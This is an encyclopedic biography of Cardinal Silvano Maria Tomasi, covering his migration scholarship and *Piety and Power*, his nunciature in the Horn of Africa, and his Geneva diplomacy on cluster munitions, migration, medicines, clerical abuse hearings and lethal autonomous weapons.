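# Silvano Maria Tomasi: Scalabrinian priest, Vatican diplomat and cardinal

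## How did a migration scholar become a Vatican diplomat?

Silvano Maria Tomasi (born 12 October 1940) is an Italian-born American cardinal. He trained as a sociologist and wrote about Italian immigrants in New York. From 1996 to 2016 he served as a diplomat of the Holy See, first in the Horn of Africa and then at the United Nations in Geneva. Pope Francis made him a cardinal in 2020.

The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church, made up of the pope and the departments of the Roman Curia that work under him. States have diplomatic relations with the Holy See rather than with Vatican City, the small territory in Rome where it is based. The Holy See's ambassador to a state is called an apostolic nuncio. A nuncio is usually a titular archbishop, who bears the name of a defunct diocese and has no diocese to run. At the United Nations, the Holy See has a Permanent Observer, who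 may speak and negotiate but does not vote.

### A Scalabrinian in New York

Tomasi came to diplomacy through a religious order that exists to serve migrants. Giovanni Battista Scalabrini, bishop of Piacenza in northern Italy, founded the Missionaries of Saint Charles, better known as the Scalabrinians, in 1887 to look after Italians who were leaving for the Americas. Their first priests reached New York in July 1888 and found a mostly Irish-led Church that wanted newcomers to Americanise quickly. Many local clergy thought the Italians irreligious, while the immigrants wanted "national parishes" where they could worship in their own language, as Alba Zizzamia (1989) recounts in *A Vision Unfolding*, a history she wrote at the order's request. Scalabrini had pictured priests who lived together and travelled out to Italian settlements, but they began to staff parishes almost at once, partly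 because canon law had trouble accommodating travelling priests, as Mary Elizabeth Brown (2017) explains in *Reconnecting with the Center for Migration Studies*. By 1906 the order had nineteen parishes in the United States.

Tomasi comes from Casoni di Mussolente, a village near Bassano del Grappa in north-eastern Italy. His elder brother Lydio joined the Scalabrinians in 1957, and Silvano was 19 when the order sent him to New York to train for the priesthood. He told Cindy Wooden of Catholic News Service that the order sent students abroad to absorb a country's customs as well as its language (*Pope picks Italian-American diplomat, migrant minister, as new cardinal*, 2020). Americans' pride in their flag puzzled him at first, but he came to see it as a sense of belonging that did not depend on where a person came from. He later became an American citizen, and at 80, after three decades of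 living mostly elsewhere, he still felt "more American than anything else".

Tomasi became a priest in New York on 31 May 1965. He studied at Fordham University under the Jesuit sociologist Joseph Fitzpatrick, according to Drew Christiansen's 2020 profile in the Catholic magazine America. Fordham dates his doctorate to 1972. From 1970 to 1974 he taught sociology in New York as an assistant professor, both at the City University and at the New School for Social Research.

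Tomasi's largest scholarly undertaking, the Center for Migration Studies, opened in 1964 at the Scalabrinians' seminary on Staten Island, when he was 23 or 24 and had not yet been ordained or earned his doctorate. Brown, who has worked in the Center's archives since 1994, explains that as Italian migration slowed and migration from other countries grew, the Tomasi brothers wanted to consolidate what scholars knew about the Italians and begin studying everyone else. The order also needed this knowledge to care for migrants outside the Italian community and argue publicly on behalf of all immigrants. In 1966 the Scalabrinians formally acknowledged that their mission covered migrants and refugees of different nationalities, as Peter D'Agostino notes in *The Scalabrini Fathers, the Italian Emigrant Church, and Ethnic Nationalism in America* (1997).

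The Center held conferences, built up a library and an archive, and published a quarterly, *International Migration Review*, which Tomasi established and edited. Lee, Carling and Orrenius (2014) recall in *The International Migration Review at 50* that international migration was a peripheral area of research at the time. The journal gave sociologists, historians, economists and others who studied migration a common place to publish. PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute, ranks it in a guide to migration journals as historically perhaps the most prestigious in the field, though it now has rivals.

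Accounts differ on when the Center was founded and by whom. According to the speaker's biography on New York Encounter's *Archbishop Silvano Maria Tomasi*, he founded it in 1966. Brown and the European Commission's directory entry, Knowledge4Policy's *CMS*, both give 1964, and the entry adds that the Scalabrinians formally incorporated it in 1969. The 1966 date probably belongs to the journal, which began in 1964 as *International Migration Digest* and is listed under its present name from 1966 in a library catalogue, CCA's *International migration review*.

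The Center named Silvano as its founder when it announced his brother Lydio's death in February 2024, in a notice that We the Italians reposted, and described Lydio as its executive director for over thirty years. Brown writes that the two brothers organised it together. According to Voce Italiana's obituary, *In Memoriam*, Lydio arrived in the United States in 1963, taught at the same seminary, and directed the Center from 1968 to 2001. The accounts are compatible, so Silvano founded the Center in 1964, with Lydio involved from early on and doing most of the work of running it.

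Silvano headed the Scalabrinians' New York province from 1977 to 1981 and from 1987 to 1989, and he used the position to press his fellow priests to deposit their parish papers in the Center's archive. Those papers became the core of its collection on Italian American life.

### *Piety and Power*

Parishes were also the subject of his best-known book, *Piety and Power* (1975), which covers the Italian parishes of the New York metropolitan area between 1880 and 1930. The book addressed an old dispute about Italian immigrants and the Church. American bishops had been calling the Italians a "problem" since the 1880s, and in 1946 the historian Henry Browne listed the charges that they did not attend Mass regularly, give money to the Church, teach their children the faith or respect the clergy.

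Brown sums up two replies to Browne in *Italian Immigrant Catholic Clergy and an Exception to the Rule* (1993). Rudolph Vecoli, writing in 1969, accepted that Italians practised their religion less fervently than the Irish did, but blamed the Church, because its officials in Italy had sided with landowners against the peasants and Irish Catholics in America were hostile to Italians. Tomasi rejected the premise. He argued that Italians did practise their faith, with their own devotional customs and under priests of their own background. If he was right, much of the "problem" came from judging Italians by Irish habits.

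In Tomasi's account, the parish also had a social function, as the "first line of defense behind which the immigrants could organize themselves". *Faith and Assimilation* (2022), by the economists Stefano Gagliarducci and Marco Tabellini, draws on his book for several of the obstacles to founding one: a church needed a building or a plot of land and an income for its priest, Irish bishops were wary of Rome's influence, and some lay societies opposed the clergy. Zizzamia's history has many cases from outside New York City that fit Tomasi's argument. In Fredonia, in the west of New York State, members of an Italian religious society built their church themselves in their free time, which makes it hard to call them indifferent to religion. But Zizzamia thanks Tomasi for his "expert guidance" through the background material, so her book is not independent support. Tomasi was also a Scalabrinian,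 and his order specialised in this type of parish and owned the press that published his book.

Later scholars have complicated this account of the parishes. American Catholicism is commonly described as an "institutional immigrant", a Church that gradually became American along with its members. D'Agostino proposes that it was also an "institutional emigrant", an extension of the Church in Italy. He points to priests who consecrated nationalist symbols and rituals and so helped to make Fascism respectable in Italian communities. On this reading, some of the group identity that the parishes protected was a political product of the Italian state. Tomasi also addressed this side of the history. D'Agostino cites Tomasi's 1991 article "Fede e patria" ("Faith and fatherland"), about Italica Gens, an organisation for Italian emigrants.

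To measure how Italian churches affected assimilation, Gagliarducci and Tabellini counted how many years Italians in each American county had lived near one between 1890 and 1920, then compared outcomes in the census. Churches might have gone to places where Italians were already assimilating more slowly, so the study relies on when churches arrived, which was erratic because priests were scarce, bishops stalled and buildings burned down.

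Five more years of exposure to an Italian church cut Italians' rate of marriage to Americans of native parentage by half a percentage point, which was 61 per cent of the 1900 average because such marriages were so rare. Their chance of having a neighbour of native parentage fell by 2 percentage points, or 13 per cent. Fewer Italians became citizens, and more of them worked, though in lower-status jobs. The causes seem to have been tighter coordination among Italians and hostility from everyone else. Local newspapers printed "Italian" alongside words like "crime" more often after a church arrived. But children born in Italy who grew up with an Italian church in the county were more likely to read and to speak English, especially where the church had a school.

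The results support "first line of defense" fairly well as a description. They give less support to the hope that an ethnic church would also ease its members into American society, a question Tomasi had taken up in a chapter on the ethnic church and integration for *The Italian Experience in the United States* (1970), a volume he edited with Madeline Engel. The churches mostly delayed integration for adults, and the case that they helped it rests on the schooling of the next generation.

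Tomasi also takes a long-term view of migration in general. In *Migration* (2012), he told Vatican Radio that it is "well documented" that migration benefits the migrants, the countries they leave and "above all" the countries that receive them, in the long run. He was by then the Holy See's envoy in Geneva, but he was speaking in an interview on the sidelines of a conference, and the published summary gives no figures to support the claim. The parish study suggests that the long run may be longer than one working life, but it cannot test his claim either, because it compares Italians who had a church nearby with Italians who did not.

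He returned to the order's beginnings in *Pioneers in Solidarity with Migrants*, published in Italian in July 2020. The book is based on letters about ministry to immigrants between Scalabrini and Frances Xavier Cabrini, the nun who brought her Missionary Sisters of the Sacred Heart to New York in 1889 and opened hospitals, orphanages and schools there. Tomasi told Wooden he learned from the letters that the Church's first step must always be "the defense of the rights of migrants".

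### From migrant ministry to the Horn of Africa

In his foreword to Zizzamia's book, Tomasi drew a lesson from the Italian parishes, writing that the experience of uprooting "calls for a specialized pastoral ministry beyond any particular nationality and culture". He had just spent four years trying to provide such a ministry. From 1983 to 1987 he travelled the country as the first director of the Office of Pastoral Care of Migrants and Refugees at the National Conference of Catholic Bishops, now the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops. Pastoral care here means religious ministry, not legal aid or resettlement. The office served migrants, refugees, itinerant peoples such as the Roma, and people whose work keeps them on the move, such as merchant sailors and carnival workers.

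In 1989 Pope John Paul II made Tomasi secretary, the second-ranking post, of the Vatican's Pontifical Council for the Pastoral Care of Migrants and Itinerant People. Catholic-Hierarchy's *Silvano Maria Cardinal Tomasi, C.S.* dates the appointment to 27 June. The Vatican's official biography, *Tomasi Card. Silvano Maria, C.S.*, lists him in the post from the end of the year. Both dates can be right if he stayed on as provincial superior in New York for some months after being appointed. He remained at the council until June 1996, but the official biography gives only his title and dates for those seven years, and Christiansen's profile adds nothing about his work there.

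Then John Paul II moved him into the diplomatic service. Papal diplomats normally train at a special academy in Rome and work their way up through the Holy See's embassies. Tomasi entered as a nuncio at 55, and his official biography lists no such training and no earlier diplomatic post. He had worked on migration for three decades, including seven years inside the Curia. That experience may be why the pope chose him for a region with so many refugees, though neither the biography nor the profile gives the pope's reasons. He became an archbishop on 17 August 1996, in the parish church at Casoni.

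Based in Addis Ababa, he was nuncio to Ethiopia and Eritrea. He also covered Djibouti, at first as apostolic delegate, a papal representative to the local Church who has no diplomatic standing with the government. He became nuncio there on 23 December 2000, when the post became a full embassy.

The official biography also lists him as observer at the African Union from 1996, but that body only replaced the Organisation of African Unity in 2002. Tomasi was therefore observer to the older organisation for most of his time in Addis Ababa, where both had their headquarters, and to the African Union only in his last year or so there.

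In May 1998 the two countries to which he was ambassador went to war with each other over their border. The fighting lasted until June 2000, and the two governments signed a peace agreement in Algiers that December. Tomasi was accredited to both sides throughout, and was also an observer to the organisation trying to mediate between them. The usual accounts of his life leave out what he did in that position. The official biography and Christiansen's profile both omit the war, and Wooden's article mentions Ethiopia only in connection with a university. He may have carried messages or pleaded for prisoners, as nuncios sometimes do, but his accreditation to both governments is not evidence that he mediated or played a part in the peace.

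Tomasi left Ethiopia for Geneva in June 2003. After the move, according to the magazine America, he helped the country's bishops found the Ethiopian Catholic University of St. Thomas Aquinas in Addis Ababa. He also raised money for the university, and was still doing so in October 2020 to pay for its expansion.

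## What did he do as the Holy See's observer at the United Nations in Geneva?

Tomasi represented the Holy See in Geneva from June 2003 to February 2016, longer than anyone before him. A year after he arrived, the UN General Assembly set out what the Holy See may do as an observer. A United Nations (2004) note on the new rules explained that the Holy See may speak in debates after the member states on the speakers' list, reply to criticism and circulate its own documents. It may not vote in the Assembly, put forward candidates, or move to adjourn or close a debate. It can sponsor a draft resolution only jointly, and only if the text mentions the Holy See.

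These limits do not apply at UN conferences open to "all States". The Holy See votes there like any other state, because it belongs to at least one of the UN's specialised agencies. It can also sign treaties. Some treaties have a committee that examines the states that have joined, which is why Tomasi answered questions about clerical abuse in 2014.

The Holy See's standing in Geneva varies by organization. It is a full member of the UN's trade and development conference and of the World Intellectual Property Organization, and it sits on the executive committee of the UN refugee agency. It is an observer at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the International Labour Organization and the World Health Organization, according to the Holy See Mission's *Countries and Multi-lateral Organizations with which the Holy See has Diplomatic Relations*. Tomasi could speak but not vote at the Human Rights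 Council, whose 47 seats go to elected member states. His disarmament work alone covered landmines, cluster bombs, nuclear weapons and, towards the end of his term, armed drones and autonomous weapons.

In *The Vatican in the Family of Nations* (2017), Tomasi counts 242 major statements by the Holy See in Geneva between 2003 and 2015, most of which he delivered. The Secretariat of State, the Vatican department that runs its diplomacy, approved every one. The speeches are therefore good evidence of Holy See policy but weaker evidence of Tomasi's own views or initiatives. He sometimes spoke more freely in interviews.

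Readers also look to the book for Tomasi's account of "soft power", the political scientist Joseph Nye's term for attraction that persuades others without a threat or a bargain. The Berkley Center's *The Enduring Power of the Papacy* points out that Nye used the papacy as an example before he had defined the term. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's Secretary of State, wrote in the book's preface that the Holy See practises soft-power diplomacy, which depends on "the ability to persuade". *America* misattributes those words to Tomasi, while McElwee's *New book shows path for international relations inspired by subsidiarity, solidarity* correctly credits Parolin.

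Tomasi holds much the same view. He told Wooden in 2020 that the Holy See brings only moral values to negotiations, not trade or weapons, and that it bases its proposals on what thousands of nuns and priests see where they work. It is hard to prove that this kind of persuasion changed a decision. Eric LeCompte, who campaigned on debt and trade at the UN, told McElwee that he had watched Tomasi "single-handedly move" global agreements on finance, trade and disarmament. McElwee's article gives no example, and many parties were involved in the decisions that are easiest to trace.

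### Cluster bombs, migrants and medicines

The Holy See probably had most influence on the ban on cluster munitions, which are bombs, rockets and shells that scatter many small explosives, some of which fail to go off and kill people years later. In June 2006 Tomasi addressed the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which governments in Geneva discuss weapons with especially cruel or indiscriminate effects. In the speech, printed as *U.N. Meeting on Excessive Conventional Weapons* (2006), he asked them to stop using cluster munitions until they had reached an agreement, and to work towards a legally binding one. He warned that the balance between military and humanitarian needs must not become "an excuse for preserving the status quo".

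He wanted the work done inside the CCW if possible. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Norway therefore took the issue outside the CCW, and in Oslo in February 2007, 46 countries agreed to complete a treaty by the end of 2008. According to the Acronym Institute, the Holy See was one of the seven states in the core group that drove the process.

Negotiators adopted the treaty in Dublin on 30 May 2008. In his closing speech, *Diplomatic Conference on Cluster Munitions*, Tomasi (2008) welcomed the fact that the treaty extended care for victims to their families and communities. He also put on record his legal interpretation that governments must leave room for a variety of non-governmental organisations in their plans to help victims. These would include Catholic charities. The Holy See signed and ratified the treaty on the same day that December, but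 Archbishop Dominique Mamberti, the Vatican's foreign minister, spoke for it at the ceremony rather than Tomasi, according to Catholic News Agency (2008).

Tomasi got the binding treaty he had asked for, though not by the route he had preferred. It is unclear how much of the work was his own, because the mission had had a disarmament specialist, the Lebanese priest Antoine Abi Ghanem, since 2000. The ban binds only the states that join it, and the United States, Russia and China never have. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 87 per cent of them civilians, and Lithuania left the treaty that year, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) describes how cuts in American aid have reduced clearance work in Afghanistan, Iraq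 and South Sudan.

Migration was the subject Tomasi knew best. On 5 December 2011 the International Organization for Migration (IOM), an intergovernmental body then outside the UN system, admitted the Holy See as a full member. In *Holy See joins International Organisation for Migration*, the British ambassador Baker (2011) reported that Tomasi had told Vatican Radio it was important "to be present" as the number of migrants and refugees kept rising.

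In his speech that day, *Application by the Holy See for Membership in the International Migration Organization* (2011), Tomasi made some more specific requests. He wanted governments to discuss how to prevent deaths on the routes across the Mediterranean, the Red Sea and the Arizona desert, and to put the right to life first when it conflicted with other concerns. He proposed that the IOM and Catholic agencies run joint programmes and share information regularly. He also asked public authorities to "make room for conscience-based service", which would let Catholic agencies work with public bodies without giving up Catholic rules. This resembles the interpretation he had put on record in Dublin, where he defended victims, as he did migrants here, along with the freedom of the Church's own organisations to serve them.

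The IOM decided only to admit the Holy See as a member. Membership gave the Holy See a vote in the organisation's council, which it does not have in the UN General Assembly, but did not commit any government to anything Tomasi had asked for on deaths at sea.

His intervention on medicines came late in his term. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, requires members to protect patents, including those on drugs. Members that the UN classes as least developed countries had an exemption for medicines that was due to expire at the end of 2015. They asked the WTO to extend it for as long as they remained in that class. They also wanted a waiver from the duties to accept patent applications for drugs during the exemption and to grant the applicants exclusive marketing rights.

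Tomasi (2015), in *Intervention by the Holy See at the World Trade Organization (WTO)*, supported the least developed countries on 10 June and asked for the waiver to last as long as a country remained least developed. He pointed out that only 2.5 million of the 4.6 million people in these countries who needed HIV treatment in 2011 had received it. Drugs for patients whose first treatment had failed cost more than twice as much as the original ones, and the next line of treatment could cost fifteen times as much. He conceded that the waiver would not be enough to attract drug manufacturers, and that some of these countries had unnecessarily granted patents on medicines. But he argued that without it, patents could stop a local industry from ever developing.

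KEI's *WTO TRIPS Council* (2015) reports that about 30 delegations spoke in favour that day. The United States objected. Shashikant's *Exemption from pharmaceutical patents agreed for LDCs*, published by a campaign group that had wanted more, reports that the United States offered ten years, the poorest countries countered with thirty, and the American ambassador settled on seventeen with the representatives of Bangladesh and Uganda. The exemption now runs until 1 January 2033. UNAIDS's *Extended TRIPS transition period for pharmaceutical products* (2015) welcomed the decision but noted that it fell short of an indefinite waiver. The Holy See was one member of a large coalition that also included European governments and UN agencies, and Tomasi had no part in the negotiation that set the final number.

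### The 2009 statement on abuse

On 22 September 2009 Keith Porteous Wood, speaking for the International Humanist and Ethical Union (IHEU), told the Human Rights Council that the Church had covered up the sexual abuse of children and that the Holy See was failing in its duties under the Convention on the Rights of the Child. The Holy See used its right of reply. According to a Catholic news report that the Archdiocese of Baltimore published, Monsignor Hubertus van Megen, a member of the delegation, read the reply on Tomasi's behalf. The Forward's *Vatican's New Defense on Child Molestation Charges* reports that Tomasi read it himself a day earlier, which seems to be a mistake. The reply went out under Tomasi's name, and the Vatican's spokesman, Federico Lombardi, defended it as an answer to "a very hard and unjust attack".

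According to the reply, between 1.5 and 5 per cent of Catholic clergy had been involved in abuse over fifty years. It also stated that most American churches facing allegations were Protestant, that abuse was about as common in Jewish communities as among Protestant clergy, and that American state schools had a far larger problem. It ended with the wish that, since the Church had been "busy cleaning its own house", others would do the same.

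The passage that drew most anger concerned homosexuality. The reply said it would be "more correct" to speak of ephebophilia, which it defined as "a homosexual attraction to adolescent males", than of paedophilia. It said that between 80 and 90 per cent of the priests involved belonged to this "sexual orientation minority", and that their victims were boys aged 11 to 17. The text printed as Tomasi's *Vatican Sets Record Straight on Sexual Abuse* (2009) has footnotes for the comparisons with other groups, though one cites only an article in a Jamaican newspaper, and has none for the figure of 80 to 90 per cent.

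The figure resembles one from the John Jay College of Criminal Justice in New York, which the American bishops had commissioned to study abuse in their dioceses. Its 2004 report, *The Nature and Scope of Sexual Abuse of Minors by Catholic Priests and Deacons*, found allegations against 4,392 priests between 1950 and 2002, about 4 per cent of those who had served, which fits the range in the reply. It also found that 81 per cent of victims were male and that more than three-quarters were between 11 and 17. These figures describe victims, but the reply used a very similar one to describe the sexual orientation of priests. Ephebophilia is an attraction to older adolescents of either sex, whereas about half of the victims were between 11 and 14, so many were barely adolescent.

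The college's second study, *The Causes and Context of Sexual Abuse of Minors by Catholic Priests in the United States* (2011), found that priests who identified as homosexual, or who had had sex with men before ordination, were no more likely than others to abuse minors. The researchers thought that priests mostly abused boys because boys were the children they were alone with. The study partly supports the reply on paedophilia, since it classed fewer than 5 per cent of accused priests as paedophiles. But that classification counted only victims aged ten or under, and critics objected that psychiatrists usually draw the line at about 13. Both studies also relied largely on diocesan records. With those reservations, the reply was roughly right about how many priests were accused but wrong about the role of homosexuality. The 2011 study came out two years after the reply, but the 2004 data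 had not supported the claim about homosexuality either.

The IHEU (2009) published the reply with its own objections between the paragraphs. It noted that the United States had twice as many Protestant churches as Catholic ones, a fact mentioned in the article the reply cited. Its main complaint was that Wood had accused the Church of a cover-up and the Holy See had answered a different charge. This seems fair, since the reply cited canon law and the American bishops' rules for removing accused priests but did not address bishops who had concealed abuse.

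Tomasi took a different tone six months later, in March 2010, when he told the same council that "there are no excuses" for such behaviour. Vatican Radio's *Holy See Representative Speaks of Abuse Scandal at UN* (2010) covered the speech. In the published accounts, he condemned the abuse outright, this time without comparisons to Protestants or schools.

### The 2014 hearings

The Holy See submitted its report to the Committee on the Rights of the Child in 2011, some fourteen years late. It had promised the report in the 2009 reply. Before the hearing, the committee asked for details of every abuse case the Holy See knew about. The Holy See declined, saying it released such information only when a state requested it for legal proceedings.

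On 16 January 2014 Tomasi appeared before the committee with Charles Scicluna, a bishop who had been the Vatican's chief prosecutor of abuse cases. The members asked why bishops had moved accused priests from parish to parish, why the Church had not required them to go to the police, and what it had done for victims. Tomasi said that there could be no excuse for violence against children. He argued that priests are citizens of the countries where they live, not officials of the Vatican, and that those countries have the duty to prosecute them. He said the Holy See would promote the convention everywhere but could enforce it only in Vatican City.

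The committee disagreed in findings released on 5 February. It held that the Holy See had joined the treaty as both the government of a small territory and the supreme authority of the Catholic Church, and was therefore responsible for people and institutions under its authority. It concluded that the Holy See had not acknowledged the extent of the crimes, and that its policies had allowed abusers to continue their abuse and go unpunished. It called on the Holy See to remove all known and suspected abusers from their posts, report them to the police and open its archives. It also asked the Church to reconsider its positions on abortion and contraception, and criticised its language about homosexuality.

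Tomasi told Vatican Radio that he was surprised by the findings, which he said ignored recent reforms and read as if the committee had drafted them before the hearing. He suspected that organisations in favour of gay marriage had influenced the members and "reinforced an ideological line". His position on abortion had some support in the convention's preamble, which speaks of protecting children before as well as after birth. The committee went well beyond abuse, which made it easier for the Vatican to dismiss the whole document. But the complaint about ideology does not refute the findings on transferred priests and silence towards the police, which rest on evidence unrelated to contraception or gay marriage.

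The Committee against Torture heard him on 5 and 6 May. Its members asked whether the Holy See accepted that rape and sexual abuse by clergy could fall under the ban on torture, and what it had done about such abuse. Tomasi repeated that the treaty bound the Holy See only within Vatican City. On the second day he nevertheless gave worldwide figures. Between 2004 and 2013 the Vatican had dealt with 3,420 credible cases, dismissing 848 men from the priesthood and giving lesser penalties to 2,572 others. For the old and sick, the penalty was often a life of prayer and penance away from ministry.

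No one had published such complete figures before. They also made his legal argument harder to accept, since a government that can expel 848 priests around the world plainly has some power over them. Tomasi's defenders can answer that this is a religious body's power over its ministers. The pope can remove a man from ministry, but he has no police in Boston or Dublin and cannot imprison anyone there. That is a good reason not to hold the Holy See responsible for arrests, but a much weaker reason to excuse it from doing what it could, such as ordering bishops to report crimes and to stop moving offenders. The figures count only church penalties and don't show how many of the men ever faced a secular court.

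The torture committee also rejected the territorial limit, saying in its findings of 23 May that the treaty applied to the acts of Holy See officials wherever they had effective control over people or places. It raised the case of Józef Wesołowski, a former nuncio to the Dominican Republic accused of abusing boys there. As a nuncio, he had been an official of the Holy See, so the argument about parish priests could not cover him. Neither committee can compel a state to act. *America* calls the abuse questions the most difficult moments of Tomasi's years in Geneva.

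### Force against Islamic State

In the summer of 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State drove Christians out of Mosul, in northern Iraq, and attacked the Yazidis, a religious minority, around Sinjar. The United States began air strikes on 8 August. Within days, Tomasi said that military action was probably necessary. He said there was a moral duty to protect people whose own government could not, and argued that the UN Charter allowed force in such cases.

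This surprised people who remembered that John Paul II had opposed the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and that Pope Francis had held a vigil against strikes on Syria only a year before. But the Catholic catechism permits armed defence against a grave and lasting harm when other means have failed, there is a serious prospect of success, and the fighting will not cause worse evils than it removes. At the UN in 2008, Benedict XVI had also endorsed the principle that other states should step in, by lawful means, when a government fails to protect its people. Francis took a more guarded position on 18 August 2014. He told reporters that it was legitimate to "stop" an unjust aggressor, but that he did not mean bombing or making war, and that no single nation should decide how.

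Tomasi went further in March 2015, in an interview with John Allen of the Catholic news site Crux. "We have to stop this kind of genocide," he said. He wanted a coalition that included Muslim countries, acted under the UN and first did all it could to find a political settlement. If that failed, he said, force would be necessary.

Tomasi reconciled this with the Holy See's usual stance by insisting that force be a last resort, that it protect victims, and that no one power take the decision alone. The campaign met these conditions only in part. Several Arab states joined it and Iraq had asked for help, but the Security Council had not authorised the strikes, and the Syrian government had not consented to those on its territory. Tomasi left it to the UN to decide what form the action should take, so he was not endorsing the bombing as it was being carried out.

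When Tomasi spoke of genocide by Islamic State in March 2015, mainly against Christians, no UN body had yet found that the group had committed it. The legal definition of genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. In June 2016 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Islamic State was committing genocide against the Yazidis, but it did not reach the same conclusion about Christians.

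## What did he argue about armed drones and autonomous weapons?

A person flies an armed drone from a distance and decides when it fires. Once activated, a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments discuss LAWS in Geneva under the CCW, the treaty Tomasi had first hoped to use against cluster munitions. Its members agreed in November 2013 to take up the subject and held informal expert meetings on it in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Tomasi spoke at the first two.

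His speeches refer constantly to international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and to aim only at combatants. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain.

### From caution to a ban

Tomasi's first speech on the subject, on 14 November 2013, was mostly about drones. Abi Ghanem, in *Remarks on the Holy See’s Statement on Weaponized Drones*, explained that autonomous weapons would have their own meeting the following year, whereas drones were already killing people. Tomasi (2013), in *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones*, told governments that large populations lived in constant fear of strikes and that secrecy made it hard to check whether the attacks were lawful. He warned that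 operators who face no danger may accept more danger to civilians. He also cited a study in which nearly 30 per cent of drone pilots suffered from burnout.

Tomasi discussed autonomous weapons only briefly. He argued that a machine can only follow its program and has no inborn sense of right and wrong, so governments should treat any further automation of warfare with "great caution". For drones, he wanted more transparency, clearer accountability, and trained operators with enough time to decide. He did not ask for a ban on either kind of weapon.

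He was much firmer on 13 May 2014, in the speech printed in Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014). He said that well-programmed machines could not truly replace humans in decisions over life and death, and called "meaningful human involvement" in those decisions "absolutely essential". He cited the CCW's protocol on blinding laser weapons as a model for acting early. Governments had adopted it in 1995, before any army used such lasers in war.

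Wooden (2014), in *Vatican official voices opposition to automated weapons systems*, misquoted Tomasi's central question. Tomasi asked about machines that make decisions "in compliance with IHL" (international humanitarian law), but the article quotes him as saying "international human rights law", probably because someone expanded the abbreviation wrongly. Human rights law also applies in peacetime and lets a state kill only in narrow circumstances, while IHL lets soldiers kill enemy combatants within certain rules. Tomasi listed the two separately in the same speech, and his argument was about whether a machine could apply distinction and proportionality, which are rules of IHL.

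In his *Statement of the Holy See at the Meeting of the States Parties* on 13 November 2014, Tomasi (2014) asked the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to renew the mandate on lethal autonomous weapons systems and to keep an official record of the debates. He also wanted them to take up armed drones and explosive weapons in cities. He said the talks on autonomous weapons did not excuse governments from discussing drones.

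He first called explicitly for a prohibition in April 2015, when he said in a speech that it would be "wise to prohibit" weapons that can kill and that escape effective human control. Vatican Radio published the speech in full. His mission set out the reasons at length in a working paper dated 16 April. De La Rochefoucauld and Saldi reprinted the paper in 2017 in *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*.

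The mission objected to the combination of lethal capacity with a possible loss of control, not to autonomy alone. Its ban would therefore cover even a fairly simple automatic weapon if the operators could lose control of it, while a weapon that picked its own targets might be allowed if people closely supervised it and limited what it could do. That is hard to reconcile with the 2014 speech, in which Tomasi wanted a human involved in every decision to kill. But the mission also defined an autonomous weapon more narrowly than most governments do, as one that can adopt behaviour its user has neither foreseen nor prescribed, and the ban would cover every weapon of that kind.

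It is unclear how much of this was Tomasi's own thinking. Abi Ghanem, the mission's disarmament specialist, presented the 2013 speech to readers of the American legal site Just Security and co-wrote the editorial of the 2017 volume. The philosopher Dominique Lambert, of the University of Namur in Belgium, wrote the studies in that volume. They define a robot much as the 2015 paper does, and Lambert's test of "anthropological consistency" closely resembles the paper's "anthropological coherence". Lambert may well have helped draft the paper, but de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi credit it to the mission alone, and Lambert could have borrowed from it afterwards.

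### A strike in a city

The 2015 paper relies heavily on the idea of prudence, which Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas understood as the ability to apply general knowledge to particular cases. The rules of war are general, so someone has to decide what they mean in the circumstances of each attack, and may have to break the letter of a rule to keep its purpose. People learn to do this through experience, whereas a program only applies rules. The mission concluded that governments could not reasonably leave such decisions to a machine.

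Suppose an army sends an autonomous weapon to destroy a rocket launcher in a city. The weapon finds the launcher beside a block of flats, with two men next to it. To respect distinction, it must work out whether they are the crew or residents trying to move the launcher away from their homes. To respect proportionality, it must weigh destroying the launcher against harming people who may be in the flats, with no common unit for comparing them. A launcher that is about to fire on a hospital justifies more risk than a broken one. An officer might also notice that the crew want to surrender, or might wait ten minutes for the street to empty. The mission's argument is about situations that programmers don't think of in advance and so can't write instructions for.

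Soldiers get such cases wrong too, sometimes out of panic or rage. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines without fear or a desire for revenge might obey the law better than people do. He designed an "ethical governor", software that would block unlawful attacks. Tomasi used the same term in 2014 when he said that such programming would not be enough. The mission answered the point about revenge by saying that a soldier seriously trained in the law and in human values can do a great deal to make war less barbaric. This is true of good soldiers, but the objection is about ordinary and bad ones, and the mission gave no evidence about how often training works.

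The paper contains a better reply elsewhere, in a passage on the human ability to hold back from force. IHL generally allows a soldier to shoot a retreating enemy, but soldiers sometimes choose not to. A machine that followed the law perfectly could shoot every time, unless someone had programmed it to show mercy.

This also helps explain why Tomasi said that technical compliance with the law, "even if possible, is not sufficient". He thought that killing someone is a moral decision as well as a legal one, and that such decisions need compassion and moral reasoning, which machines lack. So even a weapon that followed every rule would kill people without anyone having made the decision as he thought necessary. A critic could answer that the commander who launched the weapon made a decision, and that artillery crews have long killed people they never see. A harder objection is that autonomous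 weapons might turn out to kill far fewer civilians. Tomasi conceded that people apply compassion imperfectly in the heat of war, but he did not say how many extra deaths he would accept to keep human judgement.

Suppose the weapon hits the flats and kills nine people. If a pilot had fired the missile, investigators would start with the pilot. Here the commander can blame a software fault, the manufacturer can blame enemy jamming, and the programmers can say the army used the weapon in a place it was not designed for. In 2014 Tomasi called this an "accountability vacuum", in which no one could be held sufficiently accountable. The mission qualified this a year later, accepting that final responsibility lies with the authority that deploys the weapon but arguing that the authority can always plead a malfunction. The prospect of impunity might then encourage governments to use such weapons,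 for example in targeted killings.

The mission also raised the problem of intention. Under the principle of double effect, a person may sometimes cause harm as a side effect of a good act, but may not intend the harm. Applying the principle to the flats means asking what the person who chose the target intended. The commander intended to destroy a launcher somewhere in the district, and may have had no intention about this building.

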